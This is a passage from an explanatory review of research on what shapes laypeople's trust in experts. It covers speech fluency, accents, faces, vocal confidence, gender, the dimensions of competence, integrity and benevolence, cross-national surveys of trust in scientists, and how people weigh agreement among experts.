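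Schwarz's explanation is that people interpret the feeling according to the question they are trying to answer. Someone deciding whether to start an exercise routine takes hard-to-read print as a sign that the exercises are hard, and is less willing to try them. Someone deciding whether to hire a professional may take the same difficulty as a sign that the job needs one. Jargon could have either effect. A patient might distrust an explanation she can't follow if she is wondering whether the surgeon's claim is true, but be impressed by it if she is wondering whether the operation needs a specialist.

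The theory is harder to test because it allows difficulty to either raise or lower an expert's standing. Almost any result will fit unless researchers predict in advance which interpretation people will choose. Schwarz acknowledges that little is known about how people make that choice outside the laboratory.

What people want to believe may also matter. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that ease improves people's opinion of something when it helps them reach a belief they want, and worsens that opinion when it leads to one they don't want. A homeowner might therefore place little trust in a valuer who explains very clearly why the house is worth less than the owner hoped.

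### Accents and stammers

A foreign accent can make speech harder to understand, but it doesn't affect whether the speaker is right. In 2010, Lev-Ari and Keysar reported that people were less likely to believe statements spoken with a foreign accent, and attributed this to the extra effort of listening. Later attempts to replicate the result have often failed. When the effect does appear, prejudice against foreigners could produce it even if listeners understand the speaker easily.

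Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by asking listeners about a speaker's accent and how easy he is to understand as separate questions. Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026), in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, had 192 people in Calgary listen to native English and native Spanish speakers answer an interview question as job candidates. On 100-point scales, listeners rated how strong each candidate's accent was, how easy he was to understand and how likely they would be to hire him. They rated the Spanish speakers about 7 points lower for employability than the English speakers.

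Candidates who were easier to understand got higher ratings, and strength of accent did not predict the ratings once the researchers accounted for this. A candidate who was 10 points harder to understand scored about 4 points lower. The Spanish speakers were on average 22 points harder to understand, which would be enough to produce the whole gap if difficulty caused it. But listeners who thought poorly of a candidate for other reasons may also have reported that he was hard to understand.

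Difficulty in understanding a speaker affected the ratings more among listeners who thought that an accent reveals what someone is like and that speakers could lose theirs if they chose. This difference explained only about 1% of the variation in the ratings, but it fits the idea that people interpret the feeling of difficulty instead of reacting to it automatically.

Other research suggests that difficulty plays a much smaller part. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, people judged speakers warmer and more competent when their speech was easier to understand and took less effort to follow, but these two factors accounted for only about 2% to 7% of the variation in these judgments.

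People who stammer face a similar disadvantage. In *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter*, listeners heard adults reading aloud and judged those who stuttered to have lower cognitive ability, although a stutter is not a sign of low ability. *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer* reports that mock jurors who rated a witness's speech more highly also found the witness more credible, and the speech ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in credibility. But the jurors did not rate the speech of witnesses who stammered significantly lower than other witnesses' speech. The link may therefore be partly a halo effect, in which jurors who found a witness believable also gave higher marks for diction and vocabulary.

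## What do people read into an expert's face, voice and demeanour?

People judge a stranger's competence within a fraction of a second of seeing their face. These judgments tend to agree, but there is little evidence that they are accurate. In experiments, looks and tone of voice usually have small effects on whether people believe a speaker. When viewers watched whole science talks, the speakers' looks and body language made no measurable difference to what they thought of the research.

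### Competence at a glance

*Elected in 100 milliseconds* (Olivola and Todorov, 2010) reviews evidence that people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged the person's competence, trustworthiness and aggressiveness much as others did with unlimited time. A tenth of a second is too short for the eyes to move around the face, so people make these judgments from a single glance. Seeing the face for longer than about a sixth of a second changed their impressions very little.

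Much of the evidence on whether such impressions matter comes from elections. In 2005, Alexander Todorov and colleagues showed people photographs of the winner and runner-up in American congressional races and asked which of the two looked more competent. They discarded an answer if the participant recognised either face. The candidate who looked more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races. Looking likeable or trustworthy did not predict the result.

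These figures come from pooling many people's answers, and a group can be much more accurate than its members. Olivola and Todorov put a single judge's accuracy at only about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. If 41 people each had an independent 56% chance of picking the winner of a race, the majority would be right about 78% of the time. Real groups gain less, probably because their members make many of the same mistakes. *Cultural effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences* (2017) repeated the test with 80 participants and found slightly lower individual accuracy, 54.6% for American elections and 54.2% for Korean ones.

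The basic result has held up in several countries, even when the judges were unlikely to have seen the candidates before. Americans' judgments of Mexican politicians accounted for 18% of the variation in vote shares. In another study, Swiss children aged 5 to 13 played a computer game in which they saw the faces of two candidates from French parliamentary elections and chose which one should captain a boat. Their choices predicted the winners as well as adults' choices did.

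Candidates' faces can predict election results without influencing voters, because stronger candidates may have better photographs, or parties may pick competent-looking people for the seats they expect to win. But Olivola and Todorov cite some evidence that faces do influence voters. Gabriel Lenz and Chappell Lawson found that appearance mattered most to people who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television.

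Other information seems to weaken the influence of a face without removing it. When people cast imaginary votes from photographs alone, judgments of competence accounted for 68% of the variation in their preferences, compared with 31% of the variation in the same candidates' real results. Voters in the real elections also knew the candidates' parties and could have heard their policies.

### Scientists' faces

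In 2017, Ana Gheorghiu, Mitchell Callan and William Skylark tested whether looks also affect how people respond to scientists, and they describe the results in a later paper, *A thin slice of science communication*. Using photographs of real scientists, they found that people were more interested in the work of those who looked competent, moral and attractive, but thought attractive and sociable-looking scientists were less likely to do important, high-quality research. An attractive scientist might therefore draw a larger audience but seem less serious.

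The researchers then paired the faces with real science news stories. Participants judged the research more favourably when its supposed author looked competent. The effect was quite small, even though the researchers had compared some of the most competent-looking faces with some of the least. Faces also affected which stories people chose, especially when they expected a video instead of an article. A scientist's looks may therefore influence whether people hear her argument, as well as what they think of it.

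### Whether a face reveals ability

How competent someone looks depends heavily on features that have no obvious connection with skill. In Olivola and Todorov's analysis of Senate candidates, impressions of attractiveness, familiarity, baby-facedness and age accounted for 60% of the variation in apparent competence. Baby-faced candidates seemed less competent, while attractive and familiar-looking ones seemed more so.

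Faces may contain a little information about intelligence. *Assessing the accuracy of perceptions of intelligence* reports a statistically significant link between measured IQ and judgments of intelligence from photographs in a sample of 1,660 twins and their siblings. But in a sample that large, even a correlation of about 0.05 could be statistically significant, and one that weak would be almost useless for judging one person. Other researchers used photographs of 40 men and 40 women and found that people could judge intelligence from the men's faces but not from the women's.

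An expert's competence at a particular job is harder to measure than IQ. Company performance is a rough measure of a chief executive's competence. In Quartz's *The introverted face*, Olivola says that competent-looking executives earn more, but that their companies do no better under them once researchers account for earlier performance. Company boards can study candidates' records and interview them at length, yet they still appear to overvalue looks. A patient choosing between two surgeons from their photographs on a hospital website has much less information.

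### How a voice persuades

A speaker's voice can make the same words more persuasive. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) asked 24 people to read a positive television review aloud twice, once normally and once trying to persuade someone to buy the television. Another 713 people each heard one recording and rated the television 5.17 out of 7 when the speaker had been trying to persuade them and 5.01 when not (Cohen's *d* = 0.15).

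The effect was also small in two further experiments with about 1,100 listeners each (*d* = 0.18 and 0.28). In the last experiment, 1,313 people chose between two tasks after hearing someone praise one of them. They picked the recommended task 81% of the time when the speaker had tried to sound persuasive and 76% when the speaker had talked normally. Each speaker had read the same words in both recordings, so listeners learned nothing more about the task from the persuasive one.

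Listeners thought the persuasive speakers were more confident, which seems to explain most of the effect. In one experiment, listeners became more favourable even though they noticed the attempt to persuade them. In another, half the listeners read that the manufacturer had paid for the review. This made them like the television less, but the persuasive voice helped about as much as it did for the other half. An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may therefore keep the advantage of a confident voice, much as the candidates studied by Tenney and colleagues kept the advantage of a confident posture.

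### Volume, intonation, pitch and pace

Van Zant and Berger used Brunswik's lens model to find out which features of the voice were responsible for persuasion. They compared the features speakers changed when trying to persuade with the features associated with listeners' opinions. Speakers became louder, varied their volume more, raised their pitch and talked faster. Only speaking louder and varying volume more were linked to greater persuasion. The changes were subtle. When the researchers repeated the recordings with microphones clipped to the speakers' shirts, speakers trying to persuade were on average only one decibel louder.

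Intonation had no clear effect in these natural recordings, but it does have one when researchers edit it directly. In *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch*, Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston (2019) played 394 people a recording of a man describing the benefits of a laundry detergent, edited so that his pitch fell or rose at the ends of sentences. He sounded more confident and persuaded more people with falling pitch than with rising pitch, which makes a statement sound like a question. The edited differences may have been larger than those in normal speech. Van Zant and Berger also point out that changing one feature of a recording can accidentally change others, which is a risk in any experiment that edits pitch, such as Klofstad, Anderson and Peters (2012).

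A confident voice can help a good argument more than a bad one. *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2024) reports three experiments that combined falling or rising intonation with strong or weak arguments. In the first, 277 people at a Spanish university heard a case for taxing junk food. The strength of the arguments made more difference to persuasion when the speaker's pitch fell. Vaughan-Johnston proposes that people think a confident speaker is worth listening to, so they pay more attention and notice how good the arguments are. However, the strong version cited an Oxford professor while the weak one cited an unnamed student, so listeners may have been noticing credentials as well as logic.

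This effect appeared when listeners were neither pushed to concentrate nor distracted. In the detergent experiments, distracted listeners used the speaker's confidence as a shortcut, while attentive listeners had more favourable thoughts about the message when he sounded confident. A confident voice may therefore mislead both people who barely listen and people who already intend to listen closely.

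Intonation gives listeners some information about whether speakers believe what they are saying. Vaughan-Johnston cites earlier studies in which speakers' pitch fell more often at the ends of sentences when they believed they were right. But speakers can believe something false, and they can also change their voices on purpose. Van Zant and Berger's speakers rated their effort to convey confidence at 6.4 out of 7 when they wanted to persuade, compared with 4.9 when reading normally.

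Listeners tend to associate a lower pitch with confidence, yet the speakers who were trying to persuade raised theirs, possibly because people's pitch rises when they speak louder. Faster speakers often seem more confident and knowledgeable, but very fast speech is hard to follow. *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion* compared four speeds from extremely slow to extremely fast and found that confidence did not rise steadily with speed. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal speed and processing of persuasive messages*, likewise suggest that a curve may fit the mixed results of earlier research better than a straight line. Speeding up might therefore help an expert who normally speaks slowly but make one who already speaks quickly too hard for some listeners to follow.

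### Short clips of teachers and politicians

Researchers use short silent clips, often called thin slices, to separate a speaker's manner from what she says. In a 1993 study, Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal showed strangers ten-second silent clips of teachers giving lectures. The strangers' ratings of the teachers' effectiveness predicted the evaluations the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester.

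This could mean that good teaching is visible within seconds, or that the students were still reacting to the teachers' manner after months in class. Student evaluations cannot show which explanation is right. In lecture experiments by Carpenter and colleagues, students thought a fluent instructor was more knowledgeable but learned no more from her. When an actor playing "Dr Fox" gave a lecture with almost no content, the audience praised it.

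People can also predict elections from silent clips, according to research by Benjamin and Shapiro that Olivola and Todorov describe. Participants watched ten seconds of debates between candidates for governor and guessed who had won the election. They did better than chance with the sound off but not with it on, presumably because they could then hear the candidates' policies and judged by those instead. Olivola and Todorov see this as striking evidence that demeanour can outweigh words in deciding elections. But it also shows that people pay less attention to demeanour when they have something else to judge by, even if that makes them worse at predicting how others will vote.

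Viewers' impressions of a speaker can depend on someone else's demeanour. Elisha Babad found that a politician made a worse impression when the interviewer was hostile. An expert interviewed on a news programme could lose credibility in the same way.

### Whole science talks

In most experiments on appearance, people have little else to judge by. Gheorghiu and colleagues therefore tested whether superficial impressions still mattered when people watched complete talks. They used 100 TED talks about science, each 5 to 14 minutes long. One group of 73 students watched 30 seconds of silent footage of each speaker and rated one trait (competence, morality, sociability or attractiveness). Another 300 people each watched five whole talks with sound and rated the quality of the research and how entertaining each talk was.

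The table shows how strongly each speaker attribute correlated with the ratings of the talks. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Speaker's attribute | Correlation with research quality | Correlation with entertainment value |
|---|---|---|
| Looks competent | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Looks moral | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Looks sociable | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Looks attractive | 0.15 | 0.01 |
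| Looks older | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Is a woman | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Is not white | 0.06 | 0.14 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, though the researchers had expected at least some to be. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick the analysis that gave the neatest result. They repeated the competence ratings with people who knew the clips came from science talks and again found no meaningful link.

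The study could easily have missed a small effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, and the margin of error for the correlation between apparent competence and research quality ran from −0.24 to 0.15. TED chooses its speakers, so few may have looked incompetent. The viewers were probably more attentive than usual, because they watched alone in a cubicle and were paid. Someone half-watching a talk while cooking might rely more on the speaker's appearance.

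Still, the null result fits the other evidence. A competent-looking face influenced imaginary votes a lot, real votes less, and ratings of written science stories only a little. The researchers think ten minutes of explanation gives viewers so much better information about a speaker's competence that it outweighs their first impression. If so, a broadcaster who gives an expert only a ten-second clip makes her looks matter more than they need to.

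### Judging honesty

People are also poor at detecting lies from someone's behaviour. In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that average accuracy was about 54%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Faces do not seem to help people judge honesty much either. When people judged trustworthiness from faces, Rule, Krendl and Ambady found no difference between corporate criminals and executives who had committed no crime, or between military criminals and military heroes. People did judge the same person as more or less trustworthy depending on which photograph they saw. In another experiment, the researchers tempted students to cheat on a test. Judgments of intelligence from the students' faces were related to their test scores, so participants could apparently judge something from a face, though not honesty.

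People may make these mistakes partly because they confuse the shape of a face with an emotional expression. Olivola and Todorov describe computer models in which faces at rest seem trustworthy if they resemble happy faces and untrustworthy if they resemble angry ones. Noticing that someone is angry is useful, but a doctor whose mouth naturally turns down is no more likely than any other to mislead a patient.

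### Gender and race

People sometimes find women experts less credible than men with the same qualifications, but the evidence is mixed. Ozer (2023), in *Women Experts and Gender Bias in Political Media*, showed 525 Americans pairs of invented headlines arguing for and against a policy. A short line introduced each author, for example as a medical doctor or a journalist when the topic was birth control. Ozer varied gender only by changing the authors' names, such as Ryan Frank to Rebecca Frank, and left out photographs so that race and attractiveness would not affect the results.

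Participants considered male authors the more credible of the pair 51.8% of the time and female authors 45.6%. When the headlines did not mention expertise, participants chose to read men's and women's articles about equally often. When one author was much better qualified than the other, they chose a well-qualified man 66.5% of the time and a well-qualified woman 61.3%. They also chose poorly qualified women less often than poorly qualified men (41.6% compared with 46.2%). The gaps were similar for topics that especially affect women, such as birth control and unequal pay.

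Ozer concludes that women gain less than men from expertise and lose more from lacking it, but this is less certain than the overall gap in credibility. Each percentage for qualified and unqualified authors comes from only about 320 to 370 choices, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ozer's conclusion does have some support from an experiment with Israeli students, in which expertise in diplomacy made only men more persuasive.

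The gender gap disappeared in Ozer's second study, in which 804 people also saw whether each author wrote for Fox News or MSNBC, channels with mostly conservative and mostly liberal audiences. Ozer thinks politics overwhelmed gender, but the first study may also have overstated how much gender affects people's choices. Even in that study, expertise mattered more than gender. Participants chose well-qualified authors about 18 percentage points more often than poorly qualified ones, several times the difference between male and female authors.

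People do not always judge female experts less favourably than male ones. Participants in the conjoint experiment by Güngör and colleagues trusted women more than men on abortion, and viewers of the TED talks rated women's research no lower than men's. But men gave about two thirds of those talks, and the women's talks had slightly fewer views online. Bias may therefore affect who gets invited to speak, or whose talk people click on, more than it affects what people think after listening.

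There is much less evidence about race. The TED study found no significant difference between white and non-white speakers, but only 15 of the 100 were not white. The researchers had to treat those 15 as a single group, which could have hidden prejudice against some of them.

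## How much do honesty, goodwill and warmth count beside competence?

Laypeople usually want an expert to be honest and well-meaning as well as competent. In an experiment that compared these qualities, competence had the largest single effect on trust in scientists, but several signs of honesty and independence may together have a larger effect. Friendliness seems to matter much less. People around the world tend to think scientists are competent, but are less sure that they are honest or care about others.

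### Why skill is not enough

An expert can know the right answer and still give a different one. A surgeon may know that a cheap drug would work as well as an operation but recommend the operation because it pays better. Her skill does not protect the patient, and it makes her dishonesty harder to detect.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed that trust in someone depends on that person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. They were writing about trust at work, but researchers have since applied their model to scientists. Ability means the skills needed for a particular task, so a manager might trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to help the trusting person for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so most people would not credit someone with integrity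 for consistently putting profit above everything else.

Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well can help but may not want to. Even an honest and knowledgeable mentor with no attachment to the employee might hear about the employee's mistake and use the information for the company's benefit. A kind mentor with little ability could damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people about the mistake.

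Mayer and colleagues predicted that integrity would matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from others, while evidence of benevolence takes longer to gather. If this is right, integrity should matter especially to laypeople, most of whom never get to know the scientists they hear from. A scientist on television cannot care about each viewer personally, so researchers usually ask whether she cares about the public. People may infer such goodwill from similarity. According to Mayer and colleagues, employees see more benevolence in a new supervisor whose attitudes resemble their own, and shared politics could have the same effect.

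### What warmth includes

Another well-known model has only two dimensions, warmth and competence. Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, describe warmth as an impression of someone's intentions and competence as an impression of their ability to carry them out. People quickly decide whether a stranger is on their side, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions.

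Warmth in this sense covers much of benevolence and integrity. COMPASS's *Is cold but competent a problem in science communication*, an account of a talk by Susan Fiske, notes that warmth is not quite the same as likeability. But researchers often measure it partly by likeable traits. *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals*, for example, describes it as a mixture of openness, honesty, sincerity and sociability. A single score for this mixture can be misleading, because friendliness doesn't always go with honesty or concern for others, so a gruff doctor may still be devoted to her patients.

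Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, therefore measured morality and warmth separately. Their 2,780 American participants each rated four types of scientist on competence, assertiveness, morality and warmth. For morality, they rated, for example, how just and fair such scientists are, and for warmth, how warm and caring they are. This measure of warmth still includes part of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, but it leaves out fairness.

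Ratings of morality and warmth often differed. On seven-point scales, participants gave mathematicians 5.48 for morality but only 4.22 for warmth, whereas they gave zoologists 5.93 and 6.09. A low warmth score therefore does not mean that people think a scientist is dishonest.

### How researchers built the Muenster inventory

Readers often know very little about an expert they come across online. Hendriks and colleagues designed the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, a questionnaire for this situation. They started with 18 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "honest–dishonest", which 12 other trust researchers had judged relevant. They asked 237 people to read an invented blog post by a scientist who had tested a drug meant to improve thinking, and to rate him on a seven-point scale for each pair. They blurred his photograph so his looks would not influence the ratings.

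The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of questions people tend to answer alike. They found three groups, which they named expertise, integrity and benevolence. They dropped "reliable" because it belonged to two groups and "impartial" because it belonged to none. After testing the questionnaire on another 345 people, they also dropped "helpful" and "unselfish", leaving 14 pairs. The table lists the positive word from each.

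| Scale | Items |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Competent, intelligent, well educated, professional, experienced, qualified |
| Integrity | Sincere, honest, just, fair |
| Benevolence | Moral, ethical, responsible, considerate |

The benevolence scale measures ethics more than kindness. Its items "moral" and "ethical" fit Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity at least as well as their definition of benevolence. A high benevolence score may therefore show only that people think an expert is principled, not that they think she cares about them. The inventory also has no question about impartiality, although people often doubt experts because they suspect bias.

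### One impression or several?

Ratings of an expert's integrity, benevolence and expertise are closely related. Among the 345 people, integrity correlated at 0.71 with benevolence and 0.63 with expertise, while expertise correlated at 0.52 with benevolence. A correlation of 0.71 means that one rating accounts for about half of the variation in the other. People could be forming a single good or bad opinion of an expert and answering every question accordingly, or they could be forming separate impressions and reasonably expecting honest experts to be considerate.

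Hendriks and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to distinguish these explanations. They showed 137 people a blog post about neurology and six short descriptions of possible authors, in three pairs. One pair differed in expertise, with a third-semester medical student and an internationally recognised professor. Another differed in integrity, with one neurologist who had withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results and one who had pledged to publish all his data. The third differed in benevolence, with one author accused of releasing a drug for profit without properly studying its side effects and one who wanted his research to help patients. The table shows the average ratings, where 7 is the most favourable.

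| Quality that varied | Expertise rating: low, high | Integrity rating: low, high | Benevolence rating: low, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.80, 6.37 | 4.62, 4.99 | 4.45, 5.01 |
| Integrity | 4.75, 5.90 | 2.40, 5.93 | 2.51, 5.79 |
| Benevolence | 4.74, 5.91 | 2.41, 5.67 | 1.88, 5.87 |

People clearly judged skill separately from character. They thought the professor was far more expert than the student but only slightly more honest. If they had formed only one general impression, each pair of descriptions would have changed all three ratings by similar amounts.

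Participants separated honesty from goodwill much less. The neurologist who had withheld findings scored almost as badly for benevolence as for integrity. The descriptions may partly explain this, because releasing a drug without proper tests breaks professional rules and also shows a lack of concern for patients. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that people would separate the two qualities more for a scrupulously honest scientist who works only to win recognition, but they did not test such a description.

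Bad character also lowered the neurologists' expertise ratings by more than a point. Güngör and colleagues found a similar spillover between credentials. Some of the drop is reasonable, because a scientist who hides contrary results is doing poor research, however much he knows about the brain.

Gligorić and colleagues also found evidence that people don't form just a single overall impression of scientists. A statistical model with four separate dimensions fitted the participants' ratings much better than one that merged competence with assertiveness and morality with warmth. Nuclear physicists had the second-highest competence rating of the 45 types of scientist but one of the lowest for warmth. Zoologists had the highest warmth rating but were only about average for competence.

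### How scientists score

Fiske and Dupree asked American adults online how American society views various jobs. Scientists and researchers seemed competent but not warm, as did lawyers, chief executives, engineers and accountants. Another sample described public attitudes to climate scientists, and reported little distrust overall but some suspicion that the scientists wanted to gain research money. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative* adds that people also suspected scientists of wanting to hurt corporations or show their superiority.

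The question about jobs concerned society's views, so respondents may have reported a stereotype they did not share. When Gligorić and colleagues asked Americans for their own opinions, the average warmth rating was above the midpoint of the scale for all 45 types of scientist, though only just for economists.

A much larger survey shows a similar order outside the United States. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, questioned 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Twelve questions covered competence, integrity, benevolence and openness (willingness to listen and be transparent). The average score for trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers did not consider any country's average low. The table shows the average for each dimension and the share of people who answered one of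 its questions favourably.

| Dimension | Average score | Example of a favourable answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | Scientists are qualified to do high-impact research | 78% |
| Integrity | 3.58 | Most scientists are honest | 57% |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | Most scientists care about people's well-being | 56% |
| Openness | 3.33 | Scientists pay attention to others' views | 42% |

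Only 11% thought most scientists were dishonest, and 31% chose the midpoint, so the lower scores do not mean that most of the others distrust scientists. Some who chose the midpoint may have had no opinion or thought that honesty varies too much between scientists to generalise.

Cologna and colleagues recommend that scientists who want more trust become more receptive to feedback and more transparent. A low score for openness cannot show that this would work, because people might not care much whether scientists listen. Testing the advice requires an experiment that varies how open a scientist seems and measures whether trust changes.

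For their main results, the researchers combined the answers into a single score. They did so partly because the 12 questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. This measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions has a maximum of 1, so 0.93 may seem to show that all the questions measure the same thing. But alpha rises with the number of questions. If any two of the 12 questions correlated at only 0.53 on average, alpha would still be about

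12 × 0.53 / (1 + 11 × 0.53) ≈ 0.93.

There is enough room in a correlation of 0.53 for people to hold different opinions of scientists' skill and honesty.

### Problems with comparing countries

People in different countries may understand the same question differently. Suppose people in two countries trust scientists equally, but the word for "honest" implies a stricter standard in one country's language. That country's average might be 3.4 instead of 3.7, which would lower its place in a ranking.

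Cologna and colleagues acknowledged that their measure had passed only the loosest test of comparability, which is whether the questions form the same groups in every country. Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness* and found that the questions were also related about equally strongly to the underlying opinions everywhere. But the measure failed the stricter test needed to compare countries' averages, which is whether people with the same opinion would give the same answers in each country.

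Yang and Ma then used a method called alignment, which estimates comparable scores while allowing the questions to work somewhat differently in different countries. This changed the ranks of 62 of the 68 countries. Most of the changes were modest, but Uruguay moved by 15 places and the Democratic Republic of Congo by 12 in the opposite direction.

These changes do not all come from correcting the original scores. In the analysis closest to the original one, alignment worked for only two of the four dimensions. Yang and Ma name these as competence and openness in the text, but a diagram in their paper lists benevolence and openness. A country where people think scientists are skilled but dishonest would therefore rise in the new ranking simply because integrity no longer counts. Many countries may also have started with similar scores, in which case a tiny change could alter their rank.

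The reanalysis also casts doubt on one explanation for distrust. In the original study, people who thought common sense was better than scientific expertise trusted scientists less, even after the researchers accounted for other attitudes to science. When Yang and Ma used their new scores, they found almost no such link.

Integrity did not align across countries in any of the four versions of the reanalysis, which makes the international ranking unreliable. Yang and Ma suggest that cultures may differ in what they consider trustworthy in a scientist, and that a model developed for workplaces may not suit opinions about scientists. The general finding that people rate scientists higher for competence than for honesty or goodwill is better supported, because earlier studies found the same order.

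### Which qualities go with trust

In the study of 45 types of scientist, participants' trust was more closely linked to perceived morality than to perceived competence. When their other ratings were the same, participants who rated a type of scientist one standard deviation higher for morality trusted it 0.44 standard deviations more. The corresponding figures were 0.19 for competence, 0.08 for warmth and 0.05 for assertiveness. Morality mattered most for scientists who work on contentious subjects, such as climatologists, while competence mattered about equally for all types.

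Gligorić and colleagues also asked participants to imagine a serious national problem and divide 100 points of influence among scientists, politicians, citizens and others, including themselves. Scientists received 25.5 points on average, more than anyone else. Morality was again the best predictor of how many points they received (0.14), but competence was close behind (0.10), and warmth made no reliable difference. Friendliness may therefore make scientists more pleasant to listen to but give people little more reason to rely on them.

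These are correlations, so they cannot show that seeming moral causes trust. Someone who already distrusts climatologists may call them unfair for that reason. Competence may also have been a weak predictor because most people agree that scientists are competent. If everyone gave scientists the same competence rating, those ratings could not explain why some people trust scientists more than others do, even if nobody would trust an incompetent scientist.

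### What experiments and pandemic surveys found

Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of these qualities directly in *‘Follow the science’*. In February 2022, they ran a conjoint experiment with about 1,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of profiles of scientists who advised governments on COVID-19 and chose which scientist they would trust more for reliable information. The table shows how much more often they chose scientists with the better version of each attribute.

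| Attribute | Better version | Worse version | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | High | Low | 27 |
| Independence | Does not adjust decisions to politicians' beliefs | Adjusts them | 21 |
| Contact with everyday life | In touch | Not in touch | 14 |
| Concern for ordinary people | Very concerned | Not very concerned | 13 |
| Honesty | Always admits when evidence contradicts past claims | Rarely admits it | 12 |
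| Transparency | Publishes all data | Publishes none | 10 |

Seyd and colleagues conclude that competence matters most, but that conclusion depends on how they divided the attributes. Independence, honesty and transparency could all count as integrity. If their effects can be added together, a scientist with the better version of all three would have an advantage of 43 points. The profiles also told people directly how good each scientist's work was, which may have increased the effect of competence.

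The strong effect of independence fits what people say in their own words. In *They never appear on TV*, a study of public views in South Africa and Germany, several people said they distrusted well-known scientists for promoting the government's agenda or being too close to politicians. In the conjoint experiment, however, it made no difference whether a scientist balanced the evidence against the needs of business. People seem to object more to politicians influencing scientific advice than to scientists considering its economic effects.

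In a separate part of their study, Seyd and colleagues asked people about real scientists. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust was 3.3 points lower among people who believed that scientists had never followed the official COVID-19 rules than among those who believed they nearly always had. It was 1.9 points lower among people who strongly agreed that scientists' predictions about infections had often been wrong than among those who strongly disagreed. Here, distrust was more strongly linked to a sign of poor integrity than to a sign of poor competence. But people who already distrusted scientists may have been readier to believe that they broke the rules.

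The evidence is less clear about which quality makes people follow advice. Seyd and colleagues measured trust, and Gligorić and colleagues used a hypothetical task to measure influence. Cologna and colleagues cite research finding that societies with more trust in science and scientists complied better with pandemic restrictions. That research concerned overall trust, so it cannot show whether people complied because they thought scientists were skilled or because they thought scientists meant well.

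### Tone, motives and disclosure

Few studies in this area are experiments. In *Public Trust in Science*, Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026) reviewed 124 studies. About 65% were surveys and 20% were experiments, and half came from the United States.

Some of the experiments varied how a scientist spoke. Aggressive language made speakers seem less benevolent and lowered their perceived expertise even more. Enthusiastic language also slightly lowered ratings of both. A scientist who tries to seem warmer by sounding excited may therefore achieve the opposite, perhaps because people expect scientists to be detached.

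People seem to trust a source more when it gives both sides of an argument. In a study that Iordanou and colleagues describe, people were more willing to trust a source who gave arguments for and against the effectiveness of face masks than one who gave only those in favour. This agrees with Fiske and Dupree's conclusion that the public trusts impartial climate scientists more than those who seem to want to persuade.

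Disclosing a personal interest can increase trust. In another study in the review, some people trusted researchers on LGBTQ issues more if the researchers disclosed a personal connection to the subject. Such a connection may suggest that a scientist cares about the people affected, rather than about money, as a financial interest might. The type of interest could also help explain why people in Johnson's survey gave little weight to scientists' interests, while the neurologist accused of putting profit before safety received the lowest benevolence rating of the six. Johnson's respondents considered whether scientists could profit, but the neurologist had supposedly harmed others for profit.

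General assurances about scientists' motives have much less effect than information about one scientist's conduct. Iordanou and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw an infographic about how scientific understanding changes, which included the statement that most scientists are willing to change their minds when they learn they are wrong. The infographic had only a small, indirect effect on trust in science.

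People may be right to discount such assurances, because anyone can claim to care about the truth or the public. A salesman or a chatbot can also easily produce a friendly manner. Publishing all the data behind a claim is probably better evidence of honesty, since other experts can then look for mistakes. But it helps laypeople only if those experts check the data and the public hears what they find.

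## How do people use agreement among experts?

People take agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are right and know their subject. This is reasonable if the experts reached their views independently, but people often give almost as much weight to agreement when several experts are just repeating another. Learning that nearly all scientists agree on something changes people's estimates of the agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs.

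### Why independence matters

Suppose that three experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that a listener starts out thinking both answers equally likely. If the experts work separately, the probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.3³ = 0.027. When they all give the same answer, the probability that it is right is therefore

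0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93.

If two of the experts copied the third, they would agree whether or not the third was right. The listener would learn no more from all three than from one, so the probability would be only 0.7.

Listeners often can't tell which situation they are in. If this listener thinks there is an even chance that the experts copied, the probability that their shared answer is right is

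(0.5 × 0.343 + 0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.76.

This is much closer to 0.7 than to 0.93, because complete agreement is a reason to suspect copying. Experts who copy always agree, while three independent experts who are this accurate all agree only 37% of the time.

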